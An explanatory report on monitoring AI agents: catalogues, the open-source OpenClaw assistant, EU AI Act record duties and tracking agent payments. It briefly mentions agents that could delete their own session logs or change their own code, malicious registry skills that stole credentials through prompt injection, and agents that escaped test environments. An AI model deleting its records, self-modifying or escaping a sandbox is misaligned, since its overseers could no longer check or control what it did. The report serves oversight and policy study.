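The 2024 edition of the Index was broader. Its *Further Details* page describes 67 systems, including robots and research agents. The 2025 edition covers only 30 because its rules for inclusion are stricter, not because there are fewer agents. Even products that appear in both editions are difficult to compare across years, because only nine fields stayed the same, according to the 2025 *Further Details* page.

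*The AI Agent Index* (2025), the paper on the 2024 edition, found that developers shared ample information about what their systems could do but little about how they managed risks. The 2025 edition points to the same imbalance. Companies were less likely to answer the researchers' emails for the 2025 edition, which the researchers attribute to the 2024 edition's inclusion of academic projects, whose creators replied more often.

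Catalogues differ in who supplies the facts and which agents they cover:

| Type | Who supplies the facts | Coverage | Main weakness for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researched index | Independent researchers, mostly from developers' documents | Dozens of prominent products | Slow to update, and limited by what developers publish |
| Commercial or self-listed directory | The directory's operator, the product's maker or both | Often hundreds of products | Promotion and unclear standards |
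| Machine-readable agent card | Whoever operates the agent | Agents whose operators publish a card | The operator may omit or misstate facts |
| Internal inventory | The organisation that uses the agents | The agents it has registered | Outsiders ordinarily can't read it |

Commercial directories can help people find products, but their ratings need to be read with care. Appvizer's *HubSpot Breeze Agents* page invites the software's publisher to claim the listing, which gives the company a chance to influence its own entry. AI Agent Store gives HubSpot AI 88 out of 100 for autonomy, but calls the rating subjective and cites HubSpot's own website as its source. The score looks more precise than the Index's range of levels, but it doesn't show the difference between the two firms' Breeze agents.

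An agent card is a file that other software can read. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, the operator puts the card at a predictable address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to contact it and how to log in (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*). The bookkeeper's agent could read the printer's card to see whether the printer has an agent that answers invoice questions.

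Cards can stay more current than a yearly index because an operator can update one whenever its agent changes. But a monitor has to know which websites to check, and a card has the same weakness as a tool description, since the publisher writes it. Singh and colleagues also describe AGNTCY, a directory that adds signatures to agents' records, though a signed record can still contain false claims about the agent.

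An organisation can also keep an inventory of the agents it uses. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, is a managed directory where a company can record its agents and set rules for their access. If both firms using Breeze kept inventories, each could record its own agent's permissions and approval settings, which can't be recorded in the Index's shared entry. Agents that employees set up without registering could still be missing. A regulator would usually need the company's cooperation or a legal power, such as those in the EU AI Act, to see the inventory.

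## OpenClaw and agents that people run themselves

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computers or rented servers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, run commands, browse the web and send email. Unlike the products in the AI Agent Index, it has no company behind it that might hold records of how people use it.

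The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It became popular in late January 2026 under the name Clawdbot. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw three days later.

### Which records exist

Suppose the bookkeeper installs OpenClaw on an office computer and sends it the message "pay the printer". A program called the gateway receives the message. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the gateway combines the message with the chat history, the agent's skills and the tools the agent may use, then sends everything to a language model. The gateway runs whatever action the model requests and repeats the process until the task is done.

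The software vendor DarwinApps notes that OpenClaw keeps its settings and session transcripts in files on the user's machine. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the stored conversations as plain text. The user can therefore read the whole session, but can also edit or delete the record. An agent with permission to run commands could in principle alter or delete it too.

The user chooses the model, which determines whether anyone else has a detailed record.

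| Where a record may exist | With a commercial model | With an open-weight model on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| User's computer | Messages, tool calls, results and settings | The same |
| Model provider | The text sent to the model and the calls it requested | None |
| Chat app | Possibly the messages, or only their timing | The same |
| Bank | The payment | The same |

A commercial provider could probably recognise OpenClaw from the skills and tool list that the gateway sends, and count how many accounts use it. If the user buys access to the model through OpenRouter or a cloud company, that company may hold the record instead.

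NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* explains how to connect OpenClaw to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, by editing a settings file. The user changes the model's address to `localhost`, meaning the same computer, and can enter any text as the API key. Someone using a commercial model could make this change halfway through a project, and the provider would only see the requests stop.

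Running a model privately requires a fairly powerful graphics card, but many people already do it. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found about 175,000 machines running Ollama, a program for hosting open-weight models. Nearly half had tool calling switched on, so their models could request actions, but this doesn't show that they did.

SentinelLABS collected these addresses over 293 days, and a core of 23,000 machines generated most of the activity. The count covers only machines that accept connections from the internet. TechInformed explains that Ollama, by default, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. The scan would therefore have missed anyone who kept that setting.

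### Stars, commits and security reports

Without central logs, outsiders first looked to GitHub, where OpenClaw's code is public. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes Steinberger's claim that the project had over 100,000 stars about two months after it began. The total had passed 360,000 by May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), and reached 389,300 on 9 September, according to Use Apify's *What Is OpenClaw?*.

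Stars measure interest in a project rather than use of it. People can star a project without installing it, and they seldom remove the star when they stop using it, so the total would keep rising even if most users had left.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that commits (changes to the code) rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. New bug reports and feature requests peaked earlier, at 11,211 in March. These figures measure development work, which can slow while use is still growing.

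Public code also lets outsiders look for security flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The count depends partly on how many researchers were looking, and an advisory describes a possible attack, not necessarily one that happened.

### Scans for exposed machines

The gateway includes a web page for controlling the agent. By default, only the user's own computer can open it, but some users make it reachable from the internet so they can use the agent from anywhere. Security companies find these pages by sending requests to internet addresses and checking the replies.

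In *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Censys searched for the title of the control page. Cruz's employer, Bitsight, scanned the internet daily for instances on OpenClaw's default port, the numbered channel on which the gateway listens. In *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, Constantinescu (2026) reports a count by the company SecurityScorecard.

Two later counts used Censys's database. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran one search during an interview with VentureBeat, according to Claw Times. The blog CyberDesserts ran the other and published it in full in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

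| Source | Date in 2026 | Method | Exposed instances |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Censys | 31 January | Page title | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of the default port, combined | Over 30,000 |
| Constantinescu | 12 February | SecurityScorecard's scans | Over 135,000 |
| Claw Times | Late March | Censys search, query not given | Almost 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Censys search for OpenClaw's technical fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 |

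The last two counts differ by a factor of about eight, though both come from the same database at about the same time. CyberDesserts included only machines that had responded since 30 March. Maor's search may have included machines that had gone offline, or matched other software, but we can't tell without the query. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, nevertheless repeats the figure of 500,000.

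The larger figure, half a million exposed OpenClaw instances, may be too high. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports 294,000 addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools. If OpenClaw was one of the 43, the larger figure seems unlikely.

The trend is unclear too. CyberDesserts compares its 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53%. But 63,070 is nearly three times Censys's own January figure. Neither comparison is sound, because the methods differ. Censys's January search also looked only for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so it could have missed copies that already used the new name.

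All five counts measure exposed machines rather than active agents. An exposed copy might be an experiment left running on a cheap rented server. Some may be decoys, since Cruz quotes researchers who set up a fake instance to attract attackers. Like scans for MCP servers, these scans miss copies on private networks, even heavily used ones.

Most of the instances Censys found also required an access token, so a scanner could see the login page but not what the agent was doing. Scans can still help a regulator identify organisations to contact. Bitsight matched addresses to their owners and found instances in healthcare, finance, government and insurance.

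A government can also ask people directly whether they have an agent installed. According to CyberDesserts, Chinese authorities in March stopped state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and told bank employees to declare existing copies. If employees answered honestly, their declarations would include copies that no scan can reach.

### What skills reveal about purpose

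OpenClaw users can add skills, the written workflows that might show a monitor what a general-purpose tool is for. A skill can include code, and its main file is called `SKILL.md`. An invented one for the bookkeeper might read:

```markdown
---
name: pay-supplier-invoices
description: Check supplier invoices against orders and pay them
---
1. Find the order number on the invoice.
2. Compare the invoice with the order.
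3. Log in to the bank's website and enter the payment.
4. Ask the user to confirm before sending it.
```

The agent would use a browser tool for step 3, but a monitor could classify the skill as accounts work based on its name and steps.

However, a skill is still a publisher's description. The request for confirmation in step 4 is an instruction that the model might not follow. The same skill can also have different powers on two computers. Xiong and Zhang therefore separate what a skill's text declares, what the user's settings allow and what the agent does.

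People share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang estimate that it had 33,399 skills on 20 March 2026, and they counted 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Many of these available skills may have few or no users. Downloads had reached 62 million by June, with a median of 515 per skill, but 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang did not use ClawHub's install counts, which would be closer to real use, because the reported data undercount installations.

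The list of available skills also doesn't show which ones an agent has. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets agents find and add more skills on their own. An agent could therefore add a payment skill that the bookkeeper never chose.

Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills for signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using passwords, and found at least one in 85% of them. The test is loose because almost all the matches came from text patterns, and a web link could count as evidence of network access. It also didn't sort skills by occupation, so it doesn't show how much of the registry concerns finance.

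### Harmful skills

Reviewers found malicious skills on ClawHub soon after OpenClaw became popular. In early February, Fortune (2026) reported 14 skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected users' computers. Koi, the company that exposed postmark-mcp, reported 341 malicious skills, according to references in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026).

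By 5 February, the security team Antiy CERT had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how these skills stole passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills, which is another reason to distrust downloads as a measure of use. They needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old to publish, a weaker check than that of the official MCP registry, which requires publishers to prove they control a name.

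The share of skills that are harmful is harder to establish. *SoK* (2026) gives a "malicious-skill rate" of 36.8%, while CyberDesserts attributes a figure of 36% to Snyk and describes it as prompt injection risk. If both figures come from the same research, the 36.8% may include skills with security weaknesses that their publishers did not intend. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) mentions 335 malicious skills in a registry of more than 5,700, which would be about 6%.

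OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan published skills and rescan them daily, but warned that this was "not a silver bullet". Xiong and Zhang's results support the warning. They compared three scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. The scanner based on a language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, so the number of skills counted as harmful depends heavily on whether suspicious ones are included.

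Two people then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and they decided that 69 raised a concern worth human review.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Static code analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

Xiong and Zhang weighted these rates to represent 276 skills whose current version was identical to an archived copy from March. That excludes skills added or changed after the archive, so the rates may not hold for the rest of the registry. The reviewers' standard also covered more than malware.

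Researchers may find it harder to repeat this work. During the study, the public archive of skill files became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments. Xiong and Zhang could continue only because they had saved copies.

### Scoring autonomy from code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a way to assess an agent without running it, which is cheaper and safer than giving the agent real tasks and watching what it does. An inspector reads the orchestration code, which connects the model to its tools and controls what happens between steps, and scores it for impact and oversight. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

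An inspector could read OpenClaw's code to check which actions the gateway can run and whether the code can require a person's approval first. The findings would apply to every unmodified copy of that version. For example, early versions could run without a password. The first version under the OpenClaw name removed that option, although Cruz found that it still accepted the single letter "a" as a password.

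But the code can't show which options a user chose, such as whether the agent accepts only local connections or needs approval to make payments. Stein likewise argues that autonomy depends on how someone configures a system, not on which tools it has. An inspector could score the code under its strictest and loosest settings to get a range, but would need the user's settings file to place a particular agent within it.

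The program on a user's machine may differ from the published code. Anyone can modify OpenClaw, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* notes that agents of this kind can change their own code.

Users' complaints give some indirect evidence about settings. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analysed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw and identified 521 instances of security weaknesses. The largest group (35%) concerned access, including exposed control pages and overly broad permissions. People who report problems aren't a random sample of users, so this doesn't mean 35% of copies have unsafe access settings.

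### Changes during 2026

In February, Steinberger announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw, which OpenAI already sponsored, would move to an independent foundation. The move gave the project a formal organisation but no access to users' sessions.

Version 2.0 followed on 30 August with easier installation and shared cloud sessions. Shared sessions could create records outside the user's machine, depending on who hosts them. The sandbox for running untrusted code remained off by default.

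The foundation has also been trying to attract businesses. Red Hat, a software company, announced its sponsorship on 9 September, with aims that include governance and security for business users (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*). Versions of OpenClaw for businesses could let employers log what their staff's agents do, but they wouldn't give a regulator records from people who install it at home.

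OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups. If these include session transcripts, an investigator with access to a backup might recover a conversation that the user or the agent later deleted.

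## Records that the EU AI Act requires and authorities can demand

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep some of the records they hold and gives authorities ways to obtain them. When someone runs OpenClaw with a model on their own computer, there is no company that a regulator can ask for a record of the session. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm.

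The Act places most duties on providers, which develop a system or model and put it on the market under their own name. Deployers, which use a system for professional purposes, have fewer duties. Most record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of regulated products.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

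| Record | Articles | Who is responsible | Retention or deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic event logs | 12, 19, 26 | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical documentation | 11, 18 | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring after sale | 72 | Provider | The system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
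| Serious incident report | 73 | Provider | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 2 December 2027 |
| Entry in the EU database | 49, 71 | Provider, and public bodies that use the system | Before sale or use | 2 December 2027 |
| Model documentation | 53, 54 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Kept current; a non-EU provider's representative keeps a copy for ten years | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident records for models with systemic risk | 55 | Provider of the model | Report "without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |

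The December 2027 date applies to Annex III systems. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So the Act's logging duty doesn't yet apply to any agent. The model rules are already in force, although models on sale before August 2025 have a transition period.

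### What the logs would contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after sale and helping deployers supervise it. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't expressly require a record of every tool call, so the detail in an agent's log could vary between makers.

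Six months may also be too short. If an agent rejects an applicant in January and a pattern of discrimination emerges in September, the employer may have lawfully deleted the log of that decision. Data protection law can shorten the period.

The deadline for incident reports falls to ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first. The deadline runs from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so it wouldn't have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI held records of the Medicare access without searching them.

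### A recruitment agent and a calendar agent

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads job applications, looks up applicants online and ranks them. Another company sells an agent that reads a person's email and arranges meetings. Both companies use somebody else's general-purpose model.

*EU AI Omnibus*, a summary of the amendments, lists recruitment among the high-risk areas. Article 6 exempts some systems in these areas, such as ones that perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Ranking applicants would almost certainly count as profiling. Ordinary calendar management isn't a high-risk use, and the bookkeeper's payments probably aren't either.

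| Record | Recruitment agent, from December 2027 | Calendar agent | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Required | Not required | An authority, on a reasoned request |
| Technical documentation | Required | Not required | An authority, on request |
| Database entry | Required | Not required | The public |
| Serious incident report | Required if one occurs | Not required | The authority that receives it |
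| Documentation of the underlying model | Required from the model's provider | Required from the model's provider | The AI Office, on request |
| Summary of the model's training content | Required from the model's provider | Required from the model's provider | The public |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other companies' products, including both of these agents. They can also demand the data used to train and test the recruitment agent, but they can demand its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have failed (Article 74). Under Article 77, a national body that enforces discrimination law could obtain documents through the supervising authority.

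Unlike a researched catalogue such as *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the database relies on compulsory registration. Even a provider that decides its Annex III system isn't high-risk must register it. But private employers don't have to register their use of the recruitment agent, so the database won't show how many applicants it screens. Law enforcement and migration systems go in a section closed to the public.

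The calendar agent could become high-risk if somebody changes its purpose, for example if an employer tells it to read applicants' emails and decide who gets an interview. Under Article 25, the employer could then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to keep logs and register the system. The calendar company would have to help the employer comply unless the company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer that didn't realise this might not register the system, which would then be missing from the database.

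### Why the model provider's duties don't reach every log

Article 53 requires a model provider to document how it trained and tested the model, but not what each customer's product did. If the recruitment agent ran on Claude, Anthropic might hold the text that passed through the model, but the recruitment company or the employer would hold the final ranking. An authority would have to request it from one of them.

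Even the recruitment company might have no logs to hand over, because providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and an employer could run the agent entirely on its own servers. The authority could still approach the employer, because Article 74 extends the EU's general product inspection powers to deployers.

Records are harder to get from the operator of a tool. If the recruitment agent looks up applicants through another company's MCP server, Article 25 requires that company and the agent's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could cover the server's logs, but the article doesn't expressly require that. The article also exempts tools that anyone can get under a free and open-source licence, which probably includes many of the servers on GitHub.

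A national authority that can't get information about an agent's underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant (Article 75). If one company makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office generally supervises both. It can then order the company to preserve data and explain how the system works (Article 75a).

### How the Commission has used its powers

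The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the two main ones. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information that show whether it complies. If these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

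The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and how companies monitor models on the market. The other covered copyright and went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't check how many received each set.

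On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

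Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes these requests as a step that can precede a formal investigation. They are not findings that a company broke the law. In November the AI Office was still analysing the August replies, and Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possibility.

Virkkunen also said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and fines for false answers can't solve that. The Act's coverage of internal agents is also unclear. Article 2 excludes testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from development.

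### The 2024 proposal to connect monitoring data

In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed figures that governments could request before they have a complete monitoring system. Companies that host models would supply data on use by industry, and companies that make applications would supply data on purposes and tools.

| Figure | What a government could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model use by industry | Whether a critical industry relies heavily on one model | Competitors could spot gaps in the market |
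| Purpose of requests, such as screening CVs | Which uses need attention first | The same |
| Amount of tool use | How independently products could act | The choice of tools may be confidential |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse |
| Incident reports | Which failures recur | Cost, and disagreement over what counts |

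The figures are more useful together. Suppose 30 employers receive complaints that their recruitment agents reject older applicants, and 24 of the agents use the same model. If 80% of all recruitment agents use that model, a regulator should expect it to be involved in 24 of the 30 cases even if it is no worse than its rivals. The complaints could still be justified, but the regulator would need usage data to judge whether the model was a likely cause.

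Stein and colleagues compare this with medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration links population data to individual doctors' observations, and can then change a drug's warning label or withdraw the drug. For AI, they recommend starting with public reports of harm, then requesting a few figures and refining the requests based on what proves useful. Governments could also make some answers compulsory. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, for instance, lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to complete surveys.

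The EU has adopted only part of this approach. The AI Act requires incident reports, but Articles 53 and 55 don't require model providers to send regular statistics on use by industry or purpose. The August requests covered how companies monitor their models, not the data that monitoring produces.

### Voluntary access and embedded evaluators

Before August, the Commission needed companies' voluntary cooperation to examine the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is now building secure environments where it can test models itself.

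In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could discover things that testing a finished model can't reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of whether a company's monitoring covers every place it uses a model. OpenAI's monitoring apparently did not before the Hugging Face attack. Apollo assesses AI models for developers, so it has an interest in the idea's success.

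Anthropic has started giving a METR team this access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

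An embedded evaluator could interview staff and follow a model through training, which would probably reveal more than written answers to the Commission. But the arrangement is voluntary, and *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that the companies keep considerable control over which risks evaluators investigate and what the public learns. The Commission can question companies that would never invite an evaluator in, choose its own questions within the limits of the Act, and fine companies for misleading answers.

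The evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even with full access to Anthropic, a METR team would have no automatic access to the recruitment company's rankings or an MCP server's logs.

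### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A recruitment log can contain the work histories of people who never chose to use the agent, and a calendar log can reveal medical appointments. Under Article 78, authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Stein and colleagues also suggest removing personal details, limiting how many staff can read the records, and using chat logs that people agree to share, although those people may not be typical users.

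**Trade secrets.** Article 78 also protects confidential business information, including source code. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. It presents evaluators as a way for outsiders to examine this material. Stein and colleagues accept that some secrecy is necessary but warn that full confidentiality can put commercial interests ahead of public safety. One compromise is to publish conclusions and withhold the evidence. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches involving the AI systems it supervises directly, including the company's name and any penalty (Article 75d).

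**Cost.** Small companies can use a simplified technical documentation form. The AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on systems it supervises directly. Routine monitoring is harder to fund. Stein and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, while independent monitors need money and access. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which non-profit evaluators would use their own funding, though Anthropic would still control their access.

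## Combining the sources to track agent payments

An authority that obtains an agent's logs still has to connect them to what happened outside the AI supply chain. Payments are a good place to try this because banks and payment services already record nearly every transfer. The UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England have started with the agents rather than the payment records. According to the Bank's 2025 account of its approach to new technologies, the two began working together that year on the risks that advanced agents could pose to financial stability. Stein's count of public tools came out of this collaboration and included a trial in which the institute tracked payment tools for the UK's financial authorities.

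The authorities have several reasons to track agent payments. Stein mentions the possibility of an "agent bank run", in which many agents withdraw money from a bank at once. Agents may also prefer cryptocurrency, which regulators oversee less closely and is harder to recover after a mistake. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that in June 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said the Bank's rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a person check every action was probably unrealistic.

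### Five levels of payment autonomy

For the trial, Claude read each MCP server's documentation and scored it from 0 to 4.

| Level | What the server lets an agent do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | Control a computer's files and programs |
| 1 | Read information about payments | Show bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Ask for a payment without making it | Create a payment link for a customer |
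| 3 | Pay through another company | Send money through Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, with full control | Send cryptocurrency from a wallet |

The bookkeeper's `pay_invoice` would probably score 3, because its server asks a payment service to move the money.

The scale is better understood as a measure of how much of a payment the tool can carry out. The word "autonomy" is misleading here because an agent's autonomy depends on its settings. For example, one firm could connect a level 4 server to an agent that needs a manager's approval for every transfer, while another could let an agent with a level 3 server make any payment without approval.

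Level 0 also covers two different situations. In one example from Claude's instructions, a server's documentation describes no tools, and the answer given is 0, "assuming not for payments". Another example is Desktop Commander, which can run any command on a computer. It scores 0 because it isn't designed for payments, but an agent could still use it to pay the printer. A monitor who treated level 0 as "cannot pay" would miss these agents.

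### From 47 servers to 1,578

Stein counted 47 payment-capable servers in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's summary on the institute's website gives slightly different figures, 46 in January 2025 and over 1,200 in January 2026. The two accounts are compatible, because growth from 46 to 1,200 in twelve months is about 31% a month, and one more month at that rate would give roughly 1,575.

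The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold over the period, and the number of public tools grew about 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments grew only about as fast as public tools overall. In February 2026, payment servers made up about 8% of the dataset.

It's also unclear what the 1,578 servers can do. The paper's text describes them as having "payment execution capabilities", which would mean levels 3 and 4, but its chart caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include a server that only displays old invoices. The text doesn't give the number of servers at each level, although it reports a trend toward tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency.

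Six people checked Claude's scores and agreed with them 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. At that kappa, labellers would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, which happens when most servers get the same score, presumably 0. High agreement on the many servers unrelated to payments is weak evidence that the scores are right for the few that are related. If Claude wrongly gave a payment score to 2% of the other 17,810 servers, about 356 of the 1,578 would be mistakes, or nearly a quarter. Payment servers that Claude missed would make the count too low instead.

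Even a perfect count of payment servers would not measure how much money agents move, because a thousand servers might have no users and one popular server might handle more payments than all the rest together. Stein reports that downloads of payment servers also grew, but someone who downloads a server might connect it to a test account or use it only to look up a balance.

Firms' accounts to financial authorities suggest that agent payments lag well behind the tools. Breeden said in June that agents in commerce typically recommend products. In April the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that this could change rapidly, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. Neither statement includes a figure for agent payments, and both could be out of date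 within months.

### Four ways to find out about agents

Stein compares public tools with three other sources that a government could use. The table below shortens the paper's ratings. "Cost" stands for Stein's criterion "efficient and available", which also covers whether officials can get the data at all.

| | Public tools | Web scraping | Interviews and surveys | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
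| Early? | Yes | Yes | No, months or a year late | Partly, once use begins |
| Wide coverage? | Partly, mostly developers | Partly | Partly, mostly critical firms | Yes, if companies agree |
| Precise? | No, users are hard to identify | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Low cost? | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

Web scraping here means automatically collecting news, job advertisements and company websites. Stein concludes that public tools and web scraping suit early scanning, when officials don't yet know what to ask, while interviews and usage data suit closer study. This seems sensible, because a registry search costs little and might show officials that they should ask payment companies about agent wallets.

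The ratings are Stein's judgement, and some look generous. Usage data gets a "yes" for precision because a company can link accounts to groups of users. But Anthropic might know which API customer made a payment call without knowing whether the payer was a shop or a pension fund. The "yes" for coverage depends on agreements with many companies. Stein also notes that providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses.

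Surveys are also imprecise. A bank that answers "yes" to having deployed agents might have one that summarises documents or hundreds that move money. The Bank of England ran its survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full version had deployed agents. Most used them to support decisions that people made and carried out. CNA reports a figure of 52% from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The surveys reached different firms at different times, so both figures could be right for their own respondents.

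The comparison leaves out payment records, the source closest to what the Bank wants to know. Stein proposes using them in future work, along with measures such as agents' share of all transactions and how much their payments cluster in time.

### When the Coinbase wallet became visible

Stein uses a wallet from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, to compare how early each source provides information. A wallet is software that holds the keys needed to send cryptocurrency, so a wallet tool gives an agent a new ability to pay.

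An MCP server for a Coinbase wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Someone scraping company websites could have found Coinbase's announcement of an agent wallet in mid-2025. A model provider's logs might have shown the payment ability as soon as a customer used it, which could have been any time after January. Stein gives no reference for the Coinbase dates, so they are worth checking before anyone relies on the exact order.

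Surveys came last. The Bank and the FCA ran theirs in 2019, 2022 and 2024, and published the next one on 26 October 2026. A question about agent wallets in that survey could have produced its first published answer 21 months after the GitHub release. Interviews can be faster, because an official who knows about the wallet can call Coinbase the same day, but the official must first hear of it from another source.

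These are the dates on which each source could have shown the wallet to someone who was looking. Stein's documentation for servers from that period dates from about nine months after the first Coinbase server appeared. A registry gives early warning only if a monitor searches it every week or so and can pick out one important server among hundreds of new ones.

Transaction records could have shown the wallet's first cryptocurrency transfer almost immediately, but not whether a person or an agent controlled the sending address.

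### From a registry entry to a payment

A combined method would use each source to decide what to request from the next:

1. Search registries for payment tools, and record the name of each package and the tools in it.
2. Ask the makers of agent products which of those servers their customers connect to. A catalogue helps to identify the makers, but it doesn't list the servers that each customer has added.
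3. Ask model providers, product makers and server operators how many times agents called each tool, week by week.
4. Ask payment companies to compare a sample of those calls with the payments in their own records.

Officials could make most of these requests without learning anybody's name, at least until the fourth step.

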